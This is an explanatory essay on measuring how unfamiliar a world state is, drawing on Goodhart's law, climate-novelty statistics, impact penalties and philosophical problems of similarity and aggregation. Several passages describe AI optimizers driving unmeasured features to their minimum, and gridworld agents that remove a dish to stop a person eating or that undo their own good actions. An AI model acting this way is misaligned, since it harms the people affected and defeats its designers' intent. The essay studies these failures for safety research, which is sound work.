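# Measuring how far a world state lies from familiar conditions

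## Why anyone would measure how familiar a world is

A measure of familiarity gives a possible world a number for how far it is from the conditions people know. The idea comes from work on AI safety, where some writers expect powerful AI systems to change the world a great deal in pursuit of their goals. These writers doubt that human values give clear guidance in every world that could result. They propose keeping the systems within familiar conditions, the range of world states that people have lived in and formed their value judgments about.

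A world state is a description of how things are at a time, in as much detail as the measure requires. A feature is any property of a world state that the measure uses, such as life expectancy or average income. The measure converts differences in features into a distance, and a world state counts as unfamiliar if its distance from familiar conditions exceeds a threshold. The case for such a measure begins with an observation from economics that measurements become less reliable once people use them as targets.

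### Goodhart's law and its extremal form

People often cannot measure what they care about, so they measure something that goes along with it. Schools use test scores to track education, and governments use gross domestic product to track welfare. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth calls these measures proxies and asks when maximizing them does harm. In one of his examples, a university department maximizes its publication count. Research improves at first, but the staff have limited time and start submitting many variations of the same paper to journals.

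The economist Charles Goodhart described the general pattern in a 1975 article on monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) formalizes the idea. Each state *s* of a system has a value *G*(*s*) under the controller's goal and a value *M*(*s*) under the proxy. The controller does not know *G* well enough to act on it, so it accepts only states in which *M*(*s*) reaches some cutoff. Here, "pressure" means raising the cutoff.

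If *M* is just *G* plus random noise, the damage is mild. The states with the highest *M* score high partly by luck, so their *G* will tend to be a little lower than *M* suggests, but picking the highest *M* is still the best bet. The extremal form of Goodhart's law is more serious. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates it with basketball. Taller people tend to play better, yet Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 meters, could not walk without leg braces. His height came from a pituitary disorder, and the link between height and skill was observed in people without one. Worlds in which a proxy takes an extreme value may likewise differ from the ordinary worlds in which people observed its link to *G*.

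Garrabrant also gives a mathematical version. Points are scattered over a disk so that *x* and *y* tend to rise together, with most points near the center and none beyond the edge. If you draw a few points at random and keep the one with the largest *x*, it usually has a high *y* too. If you draw enough points, the one you keep is at the far right of the disk, where *x* is at its maximum and *y* is zero, because the edge of the disk now determines the result and the correlation no longer matters.

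Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes for the extremal form of Goodhart's law. An observer may have learned only an approximation of a relationship that holds everywhere, as when a straight line fits a short stretch of a gentle curve but misses it farther out. Or the relationship itself may change at some boundary, as the one between wind speed and height does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Better data from the familiar region can correct a rough approximation, but it can't reveal a change that happens only outside that region. This is one reason to track how far outside it a system has gone.

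Neth works with a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) that applies the same thinking to whole worlds. A world state is a list of numbers, one per feature, and resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. The proxy covers only some of the features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an optimizer that reaches the state with the highest proxy score pushes every feature missing from the proxy to its lowest possible value. In Neth's two-feature example, a world's value is its happiness plus its beauty. It starts with 3 units of each, for a total of 6, and the best reachable world has about 3.32 of each. An optimizer that counts only happiness ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is worse than the start, though a world that began with 2 units of each would have ended slightly better off. Neth calls a proxy locally valid when raising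 it also raises true value within some neighborhood of the starting state, meaning among worlds close enough to it.

In the simplest model in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), the world has a finite number of states, which humans rate from 0 to 1, and none gets a perfect 1. If a proxy for these ratings can be wrong about even one state, it can be catastrophic, meaning that unlimited optimization drives human value to its minimum. The paper gives the example of a railroad junction with four possible switch settings. Humans rate three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and give 0 to the setting that makes two trains collide. A proxy that copies the first three ratings but gives the collision a 1 is right about three-quarters of the states, yet a strong enough optimizer will crash the trains.

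*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can predict when optimizing a proxy will stop serving the real goal, because that would require comparing the proxy with a goal nobody can write down. It concludes that developers need to limit optimization itself. A familiarity measure limits outcomes instead, by stopping the system before it reaches states where the proxy has no record of agreeing with human judgment. This helps only if the proxy's errors lie mostly in strange states. That is a reasonable guess for a proxy that people have corrected over many ordinary cases, but the railroad example doesn't fit it, because train crashes are entirely familiar.

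### When the goal itself runs out

So far the goal *G* has had a definite value in every state, and the only problem has been that the proxy doesn't match it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes three problems: finding out what people want, deciding what an AI system should aim at, and coping with a target that changes over time. Strange worlds may raise all three. Maier and colleagues note that even a single person rarely has a coherent set of preferences for a proxy to approximate.

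The blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018). He starts from research on happiness, in which Scandinavian countries rank first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when they report how meaningful their lives are. Calling all of these "happiness" usually causes no confusion, because they tend to occur together. A child learns the word from clear cases, such as a happy millionaire with a loving family and an unhappy prisoner in chronic pain. Those cases don't settle whether happiness means having a good opinion of one's life or feeling good much of the time. Two people can therefore learn different concepts, agree on 99.9% of questions, and discover the difference only when asked to compare Finland with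 Costa Rica.

Alexander thinks morality works the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think in terms of rules agree that giving to charity is good and that stealing from the poor is bad. A moral system looks plausible largely because it fits such cases, so we can't use them to choose between systems that agree on them. But taken to extremes, the systems lead to worlds that each other's followers would find abominable. Alexander compares them to the lines on the San Francisco Bay Area rail map. The lines share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger can take any of them. After West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

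One person's moral views can also split this way. Alexander describes his own morality as something like following all the lines at once, which is easy while they share a route but impossible once they separate. He writes that utilitarianism works well enough as long as creating and destroying people is hard. If it becomes easy, the theory divides into one version that favors creating ever more people and another that opposes creating any, and he finds both awful.

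Alexander's essay argues by analogy, with deliberately wild examples, and leaves open how unfamiliar a world must be before moral systems diverge. It also overstates how much people agree in familiar conditions, since they disagree bitterly about some very ordinary matters. One reader concluded in a comment on the essay that anyone who offers a morality should also describe the worlds in which it works and provide a way to stay inside them.

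Words, like theories, can fail in unfamiliar conditions. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems create conditions that change the meaning of the terms people use to state their values. Once AI systems trade in markets, "fairness" no longer means quite what it did when a developer wrote it into a specification. Whether a human or a machine wrote something was barely a moral question before millions of people used AI to write.

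Charlie Steiner, who writes on how AI systems could learn human values, goes further than Alexander in *Goodhart: Endgame*. He denies that there is a single set of true values for a system to learn. In his view, people are physical systems, and "preferences" belong to the models that observers build to make sense of them. Even with complete knowledge of someone's brain, observers could build several good models, each with its own account of what that person wants. These accounts roughly agree in ordinary conditions, but optimizing hard for one can push the world into a state where that account conflicts with the others. Steiner recasts Goodhart's law as this conflict between accounts, rather than a departure from true values.

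Steiner argues that far enough from familiar conditions, describing people as having preferences stops working at all. He rejects the hope that some wonderful world lies where the models disagree, because what lies there is "the entire notion of human preferences breaking down, which is bad". He therefore wants AI systems to be conservative about taking the world outside the range in which the models apply. He grants that this could sacrifice a great deal if people want large changes. In his view, a world must be familiar for us to judge it at all, but plenty of bad things can happen in familiar worlds too.

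### The realist reply

Moral realists hold that moral questions have right answers regardless of what anyone thinks or feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* connects this view to the ordinary belief that people can discover that their sincere disapproval was mistaken. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral truth, as realists see it, to mathematics, where a theorem holds whether a human or an AI proves it. A realist can accept nearly everything Alexander observes about diverging intuitions and still say that strange conditions only make the right answer harder to find. Alexander agrees, writing that his problem exists only for subjectivists like himself, who think morality depends on people's own conception of it, and that anyone who believes in independent moral facts should simply do what is actually ethical.

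The reply is a weaker objection to Steiner. His claim is about what people prefer, and a realist can agree that there are no facts about preference in strange worlds while holding that there are still facts about goodness. Those facts would be little help to a designer whose AI system learns its values from human preferences.

Realism does not guarantee an answer in every case, either. Even in familiar conditions, some moral questions seem to have no sharp answer, such as exactly how much a rich person must give away. Epistemicists hold that such boundaries are sharp but that people cannot know where they fall. *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* defends this view, which fits the realist reply well. In *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, Miriam Schoenfield argues that if a robust form of realism is true, the vagueness is in the world itself, not in language or ignorance. If she is right,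 a realist must accept that some world states, possibly including strange ones, have no determinate moral answer.

J. Robert G. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, distinguishes an agent who does not know what she ought to do from one for whom what she ought to do is indeterminate. Further inquiry can help only the first agent. If moral questions about strange worlds have answers that people have not yet found, a threshold marks the current limit of moral knowledge, and designers could move it outward as that knowledge grows. If there are no answers, more study of the same questions will not give designers a reason to move it. Realists and subjectivists could still agree on where to put the threshold today.

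### What the rule leaves open

A commenter on Steiner's post objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technologies. This is true if worlds are described in enough detail, since no earlier year had exactly next year's population, prices and machines. But a coarse enough description makes all worlds in which humans live on Earth and raise children look the same.

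The rule "stay within familiar conditions" permits a world state *w* when *d*(*w*) ≤ *t*, where *d*(*w*) is the distance from *w* to the nearest known case and *t* is a threshold. Suppose *w* is a new world that resembles past ones in some respects but not others. Someone who wants to permit it can measure only features on which it matches a known case, which makes the distance zero. To forbid it, someone can include a feature on which it matches no known case and measure that feature in units so small that the distance exceeds *t*. We therefore can't apply the rule to *w* until someone specifies how to measure distance, and that choice includes much of the moral decision.

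A world without cancer and a world without poverty are two test cases for this choice. Almost everyone would welcome either one, but nobody has lived in either. If a measure ruled out these worlds, AI systems that followed it would leave in place some of the harms people most want to end. But a measure loose enough to allow anything people welcome might also allow the worlds that worry Steiner.

How unfamiliar a world looks depends partly on what the measure compares it with. This could be all of recorded history, today's world, or the no-action baseline, which is the world that would have resulted if the AI system had done nothing. If doctors were going to end cancer anyway, a cancer-free world is far from today's world but close to the no-action baseline. The choice of features matters as much. The end of cancer is unprecedented if the measure tracks which diseases exist, but it might be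 only a modest change if the measure tracks average life expectancy.

A measure can also treat features separately or together, and the results can differ because every feature of a world may be within its known range even if the combination has never occurred. Averages can hide what happens to particular people. For example, a transfer from rich to poor could end poverty without changing average income. Some researchers would rather measure how much value models, which predict how people would judge a world state, disagree about it. A measure can also cover the end state alone or include how the world got there. Cancer might end through vaccines and early treatment, or through an AI system that rewrote the genome of every newborn child, and disease and death rates could be the same either way.

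## Familiar compared with what: the reference set and the unit of distance

Climate scientists already estimate how far a place's future climate will lie from the one its people, crops and buildings are used to. They have had to make two choices that a measure of world states also requires. The first is the reference set, the known cases with which they compare a new one. The second is the unit of distance. A change of two degrees in temperature, or of $2,000 in average income, means little until we know how much temperatures or incomes normally vary.

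### Change in units of past variation

*Population-based emergence of unfamiliar climates* (Frame, Joshi and colleagues, 2017) divides the change in a place's average temperature by the standard deviation of its yearly averages, a measure of how far a typical year lies from the mean. Climate scientists call the result the signal-to-noise ratio. If a city's yearly averages have a standard deviation of 0.5°C and the city warms by 1°C, the ratio is 2. The units cancel, so the same scale could be used for incomes or death rates, and measuring a change in cents instead of dollars doesn't make it look bigger.

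Frame and colleagues named three ratios, using a human lifetime as their guide. They also assumed that yearly temperatures follow a bell curve, which let them calculate how much the old and new climates overlap and how often the old climate would produce a year warmer than the new average.

| Ratio | Name | Overlap of old and new climates | Years warmer than the new average, in the old climate |
|---|---|---|---|
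| 1 | unusual | 62% | about one in 6 |
| 2 | unfamiliar | 32% | about one in 44 |
| 3 | unknown | 13% | about one in 740 |

At a ratio of 2, the coldest three years in ten of the new climate match the warmest three in ten of the old one. A person living in the old climate would probably see a year or two as warm as the new average in their lifetime, but at a ratio of 3, most people would never see one.

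Frame and colleagues used average temperatures from 1986 to 2005 as their baseline. They projected that about half of the world's people would live in unfamiliar climates by around 2030 and in unknown ones by mid-century. The share of people passing each ratio rises faster than the share of the Earth's surface because so many people live in the tropics, where temperatures vary little from year to year and a given amount of warming produces a higher ratio. A measure of how familiar a world is to people would presumably count people, but it would then give no weight to what happens where nobody lives.

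### How far back to go

Hawkins, Frame and colleagues (2020), in *Observed Emergence of the Climate Change Signal*, moved the baseline back to 1850–1900 and used observed temperatures instead of projections. Their examples include Oxford, England, where records began in 1814. By 2018, the part of Oxford's warming that follows global temperature had reached 1.72°C, and the rest of its year-to-year variation had a standard deviation of 0.54°C. The ratio of the two is 3.2, so Oxford's present climate is unknown by the standards of the late 19th century. The same is true of more than half of the world's land.

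Nobody alive remembers Oxford's 19th-century climate, and its residents consider the present one normal. A 19th-century baseline suits buildings and institutions that date from that period, while a recent baseline is closer to people's own experience.

A baseline can also move. Suppose a rule allows changes of up to 2 standard deviations and resets the baseline every generation. Each generation would find its world familiar enough, but after five generations the world could be 10 standard deviations from where it began. An AI system that obeyed the rule could gradually lead people into conditions that the first generation would not have known how to judge. A fixed baseline prevents this, but ordinary historical change would then probably carry the world past the threshold eventually, even without AI.

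### One's own past or anyone's

The signal-to-noise ratio compares a place with its own past, but a place can also be compared with its closest match in a wider pool. In *Projected distributions of novel and disappearing climates by 2100 AD*, Williams, Jackson and Kutzbach (2007) searched the world's 20th-century climates for the best match to each place's projected climate, and called the projected climate novel if that match was poor. They projected that novel climates would cover 12–39% of the land by 2100 under a high-emissions scenario and 4–20% under a low one.

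The *Climate-Dissimilarity Dataset* from the same study also contains a search limited to matches within 500 kilometers. Plants and animals can't easily move to a suitable climate on the far side of the world. Williams and colleagues found that such limits raise the risk that species will face novel climates. Limiting the search can't lower this risk, because removing possible matches never brings the nearest one closer.

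A worldwide reference set can make two centuries of change look very small. *Novel and disappearing climates in the global surface ocean* compared modeled ocean conditions in 2000, including temperature and acidity, with conditions anywhere in the ocean in 1800. Only 3.7% of the surface was even moderately novel.

Burke, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Pliocene and Eocene provide best analogs for near-future climates*, also widened the pool in time by comparing future climates with simulations of six periods, the oldest about 50 million years ago. They projected that only 2.1% of land locations would have novel climates in 2100, even under high emissions. The scenarios and climate models differ from those of the 2007 study, but Burke and colleagues attribute their much lower figures to the larger pool. Some Arctic locations were still projected to resemble recent climates in 2100, with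 the best matches coming from far to the south. Places that are already hot and wet are more likely to have no match as they warm.

A measure of what people find familiar, though, shouldn't count matches with periods before humans existed. The early Eocene, the oldest of the six periods, predates humans and was about 13°C warmer than the late 20th century.

An instruction to compare the world "with history" could mean replacing recent conditions with older ones or adding older conditions to the pool of possible matches. Hawkins and colleagues replaced recent conditions, which made the present look less familiar. Burke and colleagues added older conditions and kept whichever match was nearest, which made the future look more familiar.

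For a society, the reference set could be the country's own past, every country today, or all of recorded history. A rise in life expectancy from 65 to 84 years would be new for a country, but people in Japan already live about that long and can describe what it is like. A rise to 110 would be new everywhere. History adds conditions that no living person has experienced. In most societies before 1800, a third or more of children died before the age of five, and a return to those conditions could count as familiar if matches from any century are allowed.

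Choosing a reference set also means deciding whose experience counts. Residents of Mumbai know life in a city of 20 million people, but a herder in Mongolia would mostly be guessing about it. Yegorova, Dobrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial climate analogs in climate change research, impact assessment, and decision-making*, note that researchers who want to help people plan for climate change can limit the pool of analogs to places their audience knows.

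The answer also depends on whether the measure compares countries or whole worlds. If every country came to resemble present-day Denmark, each would have a close match, but the world as a whole would have none because it has never looked like that.

### The past or the world without the AI system

All of these pools consist of things that have happened. Researchers who design impact penalties, which lower an AI system's score in proportion to how much it changes the world, often compare the world with something that has not happened. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the system a score at each step of

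*r* − *β* · *d*(*s*, *s*′),

where *r* is the reward for doing its task, *d* is the distance between the actual state *s* and a baseline state *s*′, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. They tested three baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated environments made of squares.

The starting-state baseline is the world when the system began. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, and the system earns its reward by reaching a goal square elsewhere in the room. It can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the person eats the sushi, the change is irreversible, and two of the three distance measures led the system to take the dish off the belt when used with this baseline. A penalty for distance from past experience could have the same effect on a larger scale, giving an AI system a reason to stop people from changing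 the world. A threshold is less intrusive because it gives the system no reason to interfere with changes that stay below it.

In the inaction (or no-action) baseline, the system never acts. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the system receives no penalty for letting it happen, and in the experiments it left the dish alone. This baseline is flawed in a different way, since it can reward a system for undoing the good it has just done.

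Krakovna and colleagues avoid that fault with a stepwise inaction baseline, the world that would have resulted if the system had skipped only its latest action. The method penalizes each action once, when the system takes it, so undoing the action later does not reduce the penalty. Comparing only the immediate results would miss delayed effects. If the system puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase may not break until several steps later, by which time it would also break in the baseline world. The researchers therefore project both worlds forward from the moment of the action, assuming the system does nothing more, and compare the results.

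Even then, doing nothing can be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe an AI system driving a car on a winding road, where the car crashes if the system stops acting. Spilling coffee in the car then brings no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it too. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, extend the point to any task that is harmful to interrupt. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues say such a default is hard to define without knowing the task. An AI system running a country's power grid would present the same problem, since doing nothing might cause a blackout.

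A world state can be close to past experience but far from the no-action baseline, or the reverse. If the world is warming quickly, an AI system that does nothing has no impact relative to the baseline, but people still end up in an unfamiliar climate, whereas a system that stops the warming has a large impact and keeps the climate familiar. Distance from past experience helps show whether people can judge the result, and distance from the baseline helps show how much of it the system caused.

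A simple inequality relates the two distances if we measure both in the same way and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Let *D* be the distance from the no-action world to the nearest known case. A system that changes the world by at most *k* leaves it at a distance between *D* − *k* and *D* + *k* from familiar conditions. If the threshold for familiarity is 2 and *D* is 5, the system must change the world by at least 3 to make it familiar again, and an impact limit below 3 would forbid that. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner lists methods for avoiding large effects among the ways to keep the world within the range where models of human preferences apply. These methods do this reliably only when the world would have stayed in that range without the system's action.

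### When every option is unfamiliar

This is relevant to the objection, raised in the comments on Steiner's post, that sometimes every option is unfamiliar. The commenter raised it after Steiner wrote that he would not trust his own evaluations in strange situations, especially situations chosen to make those evaluations strange.

Climate projections support the commenter's point. For tropical groups such as the small island states, Frame and colleagues give ratios of about 4 by the end of the century under the lowest emissions scenario they studied and more than 10 under the highest. Every scenario exceeds the ratio of 3 that counts as unknown, so a rule forbidding all unknown climates would rule out every option. If the rule exempted inaction, it could permit the worst of these climates. But a ratio of 4 is much closer to what people know than a ratio of 10. Frame and colleagues propose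 judging climate policy by how familiar it keeps the climate.

The objection therefore rules out a strict threshold but leaves a graded distance usable. The sushi experiment gives a small example of the difference. Its third distance measure depended only on how hard it was to get back to the starting state. Nothing the system did could bring that state back, so every option received the maximum penalty. Because the penalty was the same for every option, it couldn't guide the choice between them, and the system behaved much as it would have with no penalty.

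Choosing the least unfamiliar option has its own risks, because the nearest world may still be a bad one. Worlds at the same distance also aren't equally worrying. Suppose ordinary history would take the world to one state, and an AI system has picked another, equally far from past experience, because it scores highest on some proxy for human values. The second state deserves more suspicion because, as the extremal form of Goodhart's law suggests, searching for high scores tends to find states where the proxy no longer matches the real goal. Distance from the past is the same for both states, but distance from the no-action baseline is zero for the first and may be large for the second, which is a good reason to measure both distances.

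### Steady conditions and small changes

Dividing by past variation makes the same change count for more where conditions have varied less. Hawkins, in *From the familiar to the unknown*, compares tropical America with northern North America. The north has warmed more, but its temperatures also vary more from year to year, so the smaller change in the tropics stands out more clearly. Errors in estimating variation also matter more where variation is small. Frame and colleagues warn that climate models sometimes underestimate natural variation, which may inflate the very high ratios their study reports for the tropics.

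Hawkins and colleagues defend the method by arguing that societies, infrastructure and ecosystems often adapt to the range of climate they experience. A bridge or a coral reef may fail soon after conditions leave that range. The argument is weaker for moral judgment. Suppose a country's unemployment rate has stayed close to 4% for decades, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. A rise to 5% would have a ratio of 5, yet people could easily judge it. But in a country with frequent famines, the death rate has a large standard deviation, so another famine might have a low ratio and count as familiar.

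If a feature has never varied, its standard deviation is zero, so any change in it counts as infinitely far. Every society on record has had cancer, so a measure that tracked only whether cancer exists would put a cancer-free world beyond every threshold. A designer could set a minimum standard deviation for each feature, or use the variation between countries instead of variation over time within one country. The second remedy would help with unemployment but not with cancer, which exists in every country.

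The ratio also depends on the averaging period, though not on units such as dollars or cents. Averages over long periods vary less than averages over short ones, so the same lasting change is larger relative to that variation. In Hawkins and colleagues' study, more than half of the land had a ratio above 3 for yearly temperatures. For monthly temperatures, only about 40% of the land had a ratio above 2 in its warmest month, and about 20% in its coldest, when the weather varies more.

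### Where to put the threshold

Hawkins and colleagues say they adopt Frame and colleagues' vocabulary, but they swap two of its terms, calling ratios above 1 "unfamiliar" and ratios above 2 "unusual". They also add "inconceivable" for ratios above 5. The ocean study puts its boundaries at 2 and 4. *Future scenarios for British biodiversity under climate and land-use change* treats two sets of conditions as matching if they are less than 10% dissimilar, a figure chosen as a balance between finding differences everywhere and missing real matches.

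These decisions affect the results. *Future local climate unlike currently observed anywhere* (2017) projects that about 15% of the world's land will have novel climates after 1.5°C of global warming and about 21% after 2°C, but warns that the exact shares depend on the threshold. Moving a threshold changes which worlds the rule permits, but not which of two worlds is farther away.

Return times make some thresholds look less arbitrary, because a person who expects to live for 80 years can compare that lifespan with once in 44 years or once in 740 years. But these return times assume that values follow a bell curve. Without that assumption, we can be sure only that no more than one year in ten lies beyond a ratio of 3. Wars, epidemics and financial crashes produce extreme values far more often than a bell curve predicts, so a ratio of 3 may be much less remarkable for a society than for a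 climate. Hawkins writes that a ratio above 5 corresponds to an average the old climate would produce once in 3 million years, but no temperature record is long enough to check this.

A threshold can be better justified if it predicts an outcome. Yegorova and colleagues distinguish general measures of climate novelty from studies that use matching climates to predict a particular outcome, such as which species will live in a place. The second kind of study lets researchers choose the definition of a match that predicts best. For world states, the outcome to predict would be whether people still give clear and agreed judgments. Without data on that, nobody knows whether judgments become unclear or start to conflict at a ratio of 2, at 10, or at no particular ratio.

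## Choosing which features count

Measuring distance from a reference set requires a list of features to compare, as well as a unit of distance. In the 1970s, the philosopher David Miller showed how much the result depends on that list. He was criticizing attempts to measure how close a false theory comes to the truth. Some philosophers wanted to do this by judging how closely the worlds that fit the theory resemble the actual one, which requires a measure of distance between worlds.

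### Three facts about the weather

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) describes Miller's example, in which a world state has only three features: whether it is hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. The actual world is hot, rainy and windy. The obvious way to measure another world's distance from it is to count the features on which they differ. A cold, rainy, windy world is then at distance 1, and a cold, dry, still world is at distance 3.

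We can also describe the weather with two new words. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether the weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so the new description loses no information, but it changes the count of features that differ.

| Usual description | Differences from the actual world | New description | Differences from the actual world |
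|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy, windy (actual) | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The nearest world has become the farthest, and the farthest has become the nearest.

Logic gives no reason to prefer our weather vocabulary to one that includes "Minnesotan". We could call "Minnesotan" an artificial compound of "hot" and "rainy", but someone who grew up with the new words could say the same of "rainy", because weather is rainy exactly when it is both hot and Minnesotan or neither.

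Ordinary statistics can produce the same reversal. In a hypothetical society, the poorer half earn $10,000 each and the richer half $50,000. In one possible future, everyone gains $20,000. In another, each rich person gives $15,000 to a poor one. If we compare the incomes of the two halves, the general rise changes them by a total of $40,000 and the transfer by $30,000, so the transfer is closer to the present. If we instead compare the average income and the gap between the halves, the general rise is closer, because it changes only the average, by $20,000, while the transfer changes only the gap, by $30,000. Either pair of numbers determines the other, and economists use both. The Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlations between features, would give the same answer for both pairs, but some other ways of redescribing the features would change its answer.

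### Are some features more natural?

One reply to Miller is that some features are more basic than others. On this view, "hot", "rainy" and "windy" mark real divisions in nature, and "Minnesotan" doesn't. Some philosophers leave it to developed science to find these divisions, and expect the best candidates to come from fundamental physics.

A critic can answer that we often don't know which features are the real ones, and that we can't estimate distances without knowing. If all you learn is that it is raining, you can conclude in the usual vocabulary, but not in the new one, that "cold, rainy, windy" is closer to the truth than "cold, dry, windy", whatever the rest of the weather is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that evidence might settle which features are real, perhaps by showing which ones take part in causes and effects.

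That test works well on the weather. Rain fills reservoirs in hot and cold weather, whereas hot, rainy days and cold, dry ones have no obvious effect in common. But the test doesn't help us choose between the two descriptions of the divided society, because average income and inequality have causes and effects, and so do the incomes of the poor and the rich. If we follow the advice to look to physics, we get features such as mass and charge, and a measure built from those would register a landslide more strongly than the abolition of slavery. Naturalness can rule out contrived features, but it leaves many sensible lists, and the most natural list would be useless for this purpose.

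The logician Pavel Tichý replied differently, denying that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. On his account, a possibility's identity depends partly on which other possibilities lie next to it. "Cold, rainy, windy" is next to the actual world in one vocabulary, and its supposed translation is three steps away in the other, so they can't be the same possibility. This removes the contradiction but has a serious drawback. Two groups of forecasters could look at the same sky and make what seem to be the same predictions in different words, yet one group could be close to the truth and the other far from it. Tichý's reply also doesn't help a designer, who has to choose a vocabulary before an AI system can apply the rule.

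### Counting every feature

A designer has to choose which features count, because a measure that includes every feature is useless. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved this in 1969. His result is known as the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that an ugly duckling resembles a swan exactly as much as two swans resemble each other.

Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* quotes a version by the philosopher Nelson Goodman that is easy to check by hand. In this version, every group of things has a feature that everything outside the group lacks. Suppose there are three worlds, which are today's, one without cancer and one without people. Today's world and the cancer-free world share exactly two features, one that only they have and one that all three have. Today's world and the world without people also share exactly two. With *n* worlds, any two share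 the same number of features, 2^(*n*−2), because each of the other *n* − 2 worlds can either have or lack a shared feature.

Most of these features are as odd as "Minnesotan", and we would want to throw them out. Goodman argued that this requires a decision, because to call two things similar we must select the relevant properties and judge how important each one is, and importance changes with the context. An epidemiologist could find a cancer-free world very different from ours, while a geologist could find it practically identical. Neither is mistaken, and they can't disagree about how similar the two worlds are until someone specifies which respects matter.

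Blumson tries to keep the ordinary idea that things resemble each other by sharing properties. The paradox arises even if the number of properties is finite, though some philosophers blame it on any two things sharing infinitely many. Others say that not every predicate picks out a genuine property. Blumson argues that this doesn't always help, and that one influential theory of this kind implies that each thing has at most one property, so no two different things resemble each other. He prefers to count all properties but weight them by how natural or important they are. This gives sensible answers about ducklings and swans, but anyone using it to compare worlds must still supply the weights.

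A long list of features can hide important changes even if it is far from complete. Suppose a measure averages the changes in 1,000 features, each in units of its past variation. If one feature moves by 10 standard deviations and the others don't change, the average is only 0.01, even if the feature that moved was the number of people alive. Adding the changes instead gives a total of 10, but a drift of 0.1 standard deviations in every feature gives a total of 100, so ordinary fluctuations score ten times higher than the catastrophe.

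### Combining features into one distance

Even if people agreed on a short list of features, they would still have to combine them. Morreau (2010) argues in *It Simply Does Not Add Up* that there is no good way to do this. He starts with a puzzle about voting that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century. In the version below, we rank three possible worlds, *A*, *B* and *C*, by how close they are to ours.

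| Feature | Closest | Middle | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | *A* | *B* | *C* |
| Income | *B* | *C* | *A* |
| Climate | *C* | *A* | *B* |

Judging which of two world states is closer to familiar conditions by the majority of features can fail to produce a ranking. With three features, *A* can be closer than *B* on two of them, *B* closer than *C* on two, and *C* closer than *A* on two.

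In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble extends far beyond majority voting, and Morreau puts features in the place of Arrow's voters. A method of combining features should produce a consistent ranking, whatever the rankings on the separate features. If one world is closer than another on every feature, it should be closer overall. The comparison between two worlds should depend only on how those two compare on each feature. With three or more worlds, any method that meets these conditions has what Arrow called a dictator, a single feature that prevails over all the others together, so that a world closer on that feature never comes out farther overall. Kroedel and Huber, in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, show how absurd this would be for people. If noses were the dictator, a man whose nose was more like Julius Caesar's than Pompey's was would resemble Caesar more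 than Pompey did, even if he and Caesar had little else in common.

Morreau shows that it isn't enough to use numbers instead of rankings, as a measure of world states normally would. His proof covers scales like Celsius and Fahrenheit, whose unit and zero point are arbitrary. If each feature has its own scale of this kind and we compare only two worlds, we can learn from the numbers only which world is closer on each feature, because changing the unit and zero point can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order.

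Kroedel and Huber answer with an example about hiring. A department chooses Alice, who has published one book and 40 articles. Brenda has 40 articles and no book, and Charlotte has one book and no articles. Brenda's record is more like Alice's overall, and she would have been the second choice. If Alice and Brenda had only two articles each, Charlotte would still be closer to Alice on books and Brenda would still be closer on articles, so the rankings would be the same, but Charlotte's record would be more like Alice's overall. A method that uses only rankings can't produce both results. A weighted sum can, as long as a book counts for more than two articles and fewer than 40.

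The weighted sum works because it puts books and articles on a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) reports the same condition for combining people's preferences. The economist Amartya Sen found that measuring the strength of preferences doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless we can also compare strengths between people. Dividing each change by its past variation, as climate scientists do, gives features a common unit and a natural zero at no change, so Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a distance of this kind. But the common unit doesn't show that two standard deviations of rainfall matter as much as two standard deviations of child mortality, so someone still has to decide how much weight each gets.

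We could also avoid Arrow's theorem by grading each feature as "unchanged", "somewhat changed" or "greatly changed" and ranking worlds by their median grade. With an odd number of features, this method meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, provided that "greatly changed" means the same for every feature. But it would make a poor safety rule, because the median grade would be "unchanged" even if four out of nine features changed beyond recognition and the other five stayed the same.

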